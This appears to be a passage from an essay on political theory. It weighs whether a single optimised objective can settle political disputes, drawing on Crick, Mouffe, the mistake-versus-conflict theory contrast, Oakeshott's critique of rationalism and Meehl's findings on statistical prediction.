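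If analysts may add a new term whenever somebody objects, the objective rules nothing out, because some version of it will rank whatever the town does highest. Brown's proof limits this problem only if outcomes have a fixed description and everyone shares one ranking. If analysts fix the terms in advance, the objective can guide decisions, but it can also be wrong. That is less serious than it sounds, because any useful standard can be wrong, including a constitution. Still, people who think the objective is wrong will ask why it should bind them. Adding a term for legitimacy doesn't settle this, since they may reject its weight too. If the town votes on the weight, the vote's authority has to come from something other than the score.

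### Politics as lasting conflict

Some theorists think the search for a common objective misunderstands politics. In *In Defence of Politics* (1962), Bernard Crick described politics as the way a divided society governs itself without one group crushing the others, with rulers conciliating rival interests by giving them a share of power. He thought politics needed defending against technology as well as ideology, because people impressed by engineering tend to treat every conflict as a technical problem.

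In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), Chantal Mouffe argues that conflict is permanent, that every consensus excludes somebody, and that democracy should turn enemies into adversaries, who try to win but accept their opponents' right to do the same. In later work she warned that when the main parties converge on the centre, frustrated voters turn to movements that treat their opponents as enemies. On this view, politicians who present one policy as the technically correct answer would make conflict more dangerous by leaving it no legitimate outlet.

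Critics reply that Mouffe's adversaries must already share a commitment to liberty and equality, which is a substantial consensus. They add that she says little about which institutions would keep adversaries from becoming enemies. Crick's conciliation favours groups strong enough to cause trouble, so a stable compromise may give almost nothing to people who are poor and unorganised, whereas an objective that counts everyone's welfare at least includes them.

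In 2018 the blogger Scott Alexander popularised a related contrast between "mistake theorists" and "conflict theorists". Mistake theorists think politics is like medicine, where people argue over the diagnosis but want the patient to recover. Conflict theorists see it as a struggle between groups that want different things. Optimisation suits the mistake theorists' view much better. But better forecasts would not have persuaded most slave-owners to free their slaves, because slavery served their interests. Conflict theorists still need facts. For example, a union fighting for a higher minimum wage has to know whether the increase would put its members out of work, and it won't find out if it dismisses every unwelcome study as employer propaganda.

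Michael Oakeshott based his objection on the distinction in his essay *Rationalism in Politics* (1947) between technical knowledge, which can be written down, and practical knowledge, which people acquire only by doing something. A cookery book summarises what cooks already know and is little use to someone who has never been in a kitchen. Rationalists, he thought, mistake technical knowledge for the whole skill and treat politics as engineering. Hayek argued that planners lack the information to reach their goals, but Oakeshott thought even the goals were crude summaries of a way of life. He saw Hayek's alternative as a plan to resist all planning, and therefore as rationalist politics too.

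There is good evidence against relying too heavily on practical knowledge. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies comparing experts' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, and the formulas nearly always did at least as well. The predictions had a clear right answer, such as whether a student would pass, so the results are stronger evidence against Oakeshott's view of skill than against his view of goals.

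Oakeshott's view of goals does not deal well with people whom a tradition excludes. He held that reformers should look for inconsistencies in existing arrangements. The good argument for giving women the vote, he wrote, was that they had already gained equal standing in most other important respects. By that reasoning, women without that standing would have had a weaker case for the vote.
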